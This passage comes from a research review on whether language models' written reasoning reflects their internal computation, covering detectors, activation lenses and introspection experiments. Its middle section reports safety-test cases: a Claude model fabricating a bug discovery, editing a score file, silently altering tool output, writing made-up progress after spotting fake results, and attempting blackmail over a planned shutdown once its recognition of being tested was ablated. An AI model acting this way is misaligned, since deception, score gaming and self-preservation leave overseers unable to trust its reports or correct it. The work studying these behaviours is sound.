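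Some steps look like turning points, as when a model writes "wait" and reconsiders. Boppana and colleagues asked whether these too were for show. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the rest. This suggests that such steps are more common when the model is uncertain, but still occur when it is confident.

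The timing of written reconsiderations was less consistent. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU, they were twice as common after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the shift, so writing the doubt may have helped change the internal state. These patterns changed considerably when the researchers altered the window size or how large a shift had to be to count.

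Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without looking at activations. They had a model continue its reasoning 50 times from a given point and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. The importance of a step is its advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the chance after adding step $a$.

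In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar doubts about its own work. The first, that it might have misread the problem, had no effect on its chance of reaching the correct final answer. The second, that the coordinates of one point might be wrong, exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Language models asked to identify the important reasoning steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training a model for the task helped a great deal when the final answer was wrong, but when the answer was right, even the trained model found only a small part of what could be detected. The text therefore gives limited information about which of its steps mattered.

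Du and colleagues also found that stronger models often had a good chance of success from the first step. When Qwen3-1.7B's longer "thinking" mode was switched on, the share of its responses that were likely at every step to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. The researchers describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins.

That description overstates the result if it means that the model already has the answer, because each of the 50 continuations included further written reasoning. Suppose a problem requires 12 × 15, and the model writes out the multiplication correctly in every continuation. Its chance of success is high from the start, and the step that gives 180 has an advantage of zero because every continuation would have included it, but the model may still need to write that step. Forced answers are the better test of what a model can do without the text,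 because they cut it off.

### Detecting unfaithful text from activations

A detector could learn to tell faithful reasoning from unfaithful reasoning if the two leave different traces inside a model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector, VERITAS, which uses the J-lens to turn activations into words the model is disposed to produce.

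VERITAS divides a chain of thought into five phases. For each phase and layer, the researchers took questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful answer, averaged the difference between the two answers' activations, and found the five words whose J-lens vectors best matched that average. In one dataset, the most useful words included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". For a new chain of thought, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations match such words, in which layers and phases they match, and how the match changes from one phase or layer to the next. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to label the chain of thought faithful or unfaithful.

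The researchers tested VERITAS on five datasets and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts. A detector that always gives the same verdict scores 0.5, even on imbalanced data. VERITAS averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with those from Llama-3.1-8B. The best competing method on Qwen tracked the answer's probability through the reasoning and scored 0.655. On Llama, the best was an ordinary probe at the end of the reasoning, which scored 0.644.

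The meaning of these scores depends on how the texts were labeled. In one set, all the answers follow a misleading hint, and a text counts as faithful if it admits relying on the hint. In the other four, expert annotators judged whether each text was faithful. Neither kind of label comes from tracing how the answer was computed. VERITAS learns to use activations to predict the result of a hint test or a human reader's judgment.

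VERITAS also mostly uses activations from models that didn't write the reasoning. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of the texts, and the researchers fed those texts through Qwen and Llama to obtain activations. Those activations can't contain a computation that the original model left out of its text, unless Qwen or Llama happens to repeat it.

The detector may therefore be picking up features of the unfaithful text itself. A classifier trained on Llama's activations kept 81% to 89% of its balanced accuracy when the researchers applied it to Qwen's, depending on how coarsely they grouped the layers. Wang and colleagues present this as a strength, but the same result would be expected if the signal were in the text that both models read. Their main comparison included language models asked to judge the text, which did poorly, but it did not include a classifier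 trained on the text alone. A stricter test would use only text written by the model being tested, with labels based on interventions in that model.

### Assessments missing from the output

The J-lens can also show an assessment that a model has made but not written down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several such cases from Anthropic's safety tests of its own models.

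In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on model internals, and the tester returned invented results saying that Anthropic had closed its team in that field. While the model was reading them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had evidently recognised the results as false. In its reply, it didn't mention the results or that they were false, and described made-up progress instead.

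Other cases come from Claude Opus 4.6. After failing to find a bug in some software, the model decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" before its text mentioned deception. When the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that produced them, the lens showed "manipulation". When it silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value, the lens showed "secret" just after the wrong output.

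The internal assessment can contradict the text. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then forced it to begin its answer with the option it liked less. Right after the forced choice, the lens strongly showed "BUT", yet the model went on to argue for the forced option in 88% of cases. The "BUT" signal was much weaker when the forced text was a factual error, which the model usually corrected.

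In most of these examples, the researchers read the activations without changing them, so the words could reflect an accurate understanding of the situation rather than the reason for the model's behaviour. One test that did include an intervention had Sonnet 4.5 act as an email assistant and learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

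The researchers ablated the directions for words about the scenario being artificial. The share of responses in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Recognising the test had therefore helped keep the model from blackmail, but the model still refused in most runs without that recognition, often on ethical grounds.

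In this case, the lens shows only words, not a covert rollout in which the model imagines blackmail, then its effect on the executive, then its own survival. "Shutdown" represents a future event, but the emails had already announced it, and the researchers didn't test whether the model had derived any outcome from the act of threatening the executive. The cases show that a model can hold a relevant judgement without writing it down, and the ablation shows that such a judgement can affect what the model does.

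### What models can report about their activations

If a model contains assessments like these, it might be able to report them when asked. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding a known concept to a Claude model's activations. He told the model in the prompt that researchers might inject a "thought", and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

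Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and only when the researchers used the best layer and strength. Production models never falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The successful reports came before the concept had affected anything the model wrote, so the model couldn't have based them on its own text. The model may have invented other details, such as its remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

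In another experiment, a model's report depended on its internal states but was still misleading. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If they had also injected "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word, but the reason it gave for thinking of it was made up and had no basis in the activations.

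Detecting an injection and identifying it also seem to be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Its wrong guesses had no apparent connection with the injected concept, and 74.8% of them were "apple".

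Some of the positive reports are doubtful. With one of the more effective injection settings, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found more positive answers to the question about injected thoughts than to control questions like this one, at least in some layers.

Macar and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) found a circuit that could explain the difference between detecting an injected concept and identifying it. In Gemma-3 27B, one set of features produces "no" as the default answer, and many different injections activate earlier features that suppress this default. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. Ablating the direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. The usual tests may therefore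 understate how much these models can detect.

Models that report concepts injected into their activations may not be detecting something specific to their internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt, rather than an edit to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when told to distinguish the two. They seem to detect that something is unusual, whatever caused it.

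Singh and colleagues set a high standard for introspection, requiring a model to represent facts about its own representations. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. That report would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but it would involve no self-monitoring in their sense. Lindsey uses a more functional definition and acknowledges that his experiments don't directly demonstrate that models represent facts about their own representations.

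The modest reading of these experiments is enough to raise concern about written reasoning. Researchers insert a single concept into a model at considerable strength and ask about it, and the model usually fails to name it. Reporting a chain of silent steps in the right order would be much harder, and none of these experiments tests that.

### Is the reasoning in the activations or in the text?

Some researchers conclude that reasoning happens mainly outside the written steps. Wenshuo Wang's *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) compares three possibilities: reasoning happens mainly in the model's changing hidden states, which the text only partially reports; it happens mainly through the text; or writing helps because it adds computation, whatever form that computation takes.

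Wang's default assumption is that models reason in their hidden states rather than in the text they write. Probes can find answers before the text gives them, and steering internal features can improve reasoning without any written steps. Extra computation explains why some models benefit from filler tokens, but not why changing a specific internal state changes the answer in a particular way. Wang discounts much of the evidence that reasoning happens in the text, because asking a model to write out its reasoning usually changes both what it writes and how much computation it does.

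Levy and colleagues, whom Du and colleagues cite, instead suggest treating a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", something the model uses to compute and not necessarily a message to a reader. Similarly, a person doing long division on paper may need the written figures to finish the calculation, even though they don't explain why each step is valid.

This second view has strong support for long tasks, because an ordinary language model can only pass a result through all its layers again by writing it down. It also fits the finding that ablating the J-space impairs written mathematics much less than immediate answers. In the geometry problem, correcting the sign error changed what the model later concluded. Wang accepts that text can be an essential part of reasoning when a task requires explicit intermediate steps, but treats such tasks as exceptions.

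Whether they are exceptions depends on what people use models for. Much of the evidence for early internal answers comes from multiple-choice questions, which a model may be able to answer from recall alone. An agent that spends hours on a software task can't do all of the work in one forward pass. Even then, the network computes each new line of text internally, so hidden states are always involved. The disagreement is over how much of the problem a model solves between one written result and the next.

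Wang proposes testing whether written reasoning contributes to the answer by changing the content of a step while holding the amount of computation fixed. If the answer changes accordingly, and filler of the same length can't replace the step, then the text contributes. An edit test comes close to this. A matching internal experiment would change the hidden state and leave the text alone. Comparing the two results would show whether the text or the hidden state has more influence on the answer.

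Training a model on what it would write can also change its silent processing, which blurs the line between text and hidden states. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection if someone interrupted its work and asked for one. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space during the work, and ablating them removed most of the improvement.

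A model can also use its written text in a calculation and still misdescribe that calculation. Once Haiku had written 0.8 in the cosine problem, every later step could use that number. Haiku may have multiplied it by 5 to get 4, or it may have copied the 4 from the prompt. In either case, Haiku presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine, although it had obtained the number by dividing the user's answer by 5.
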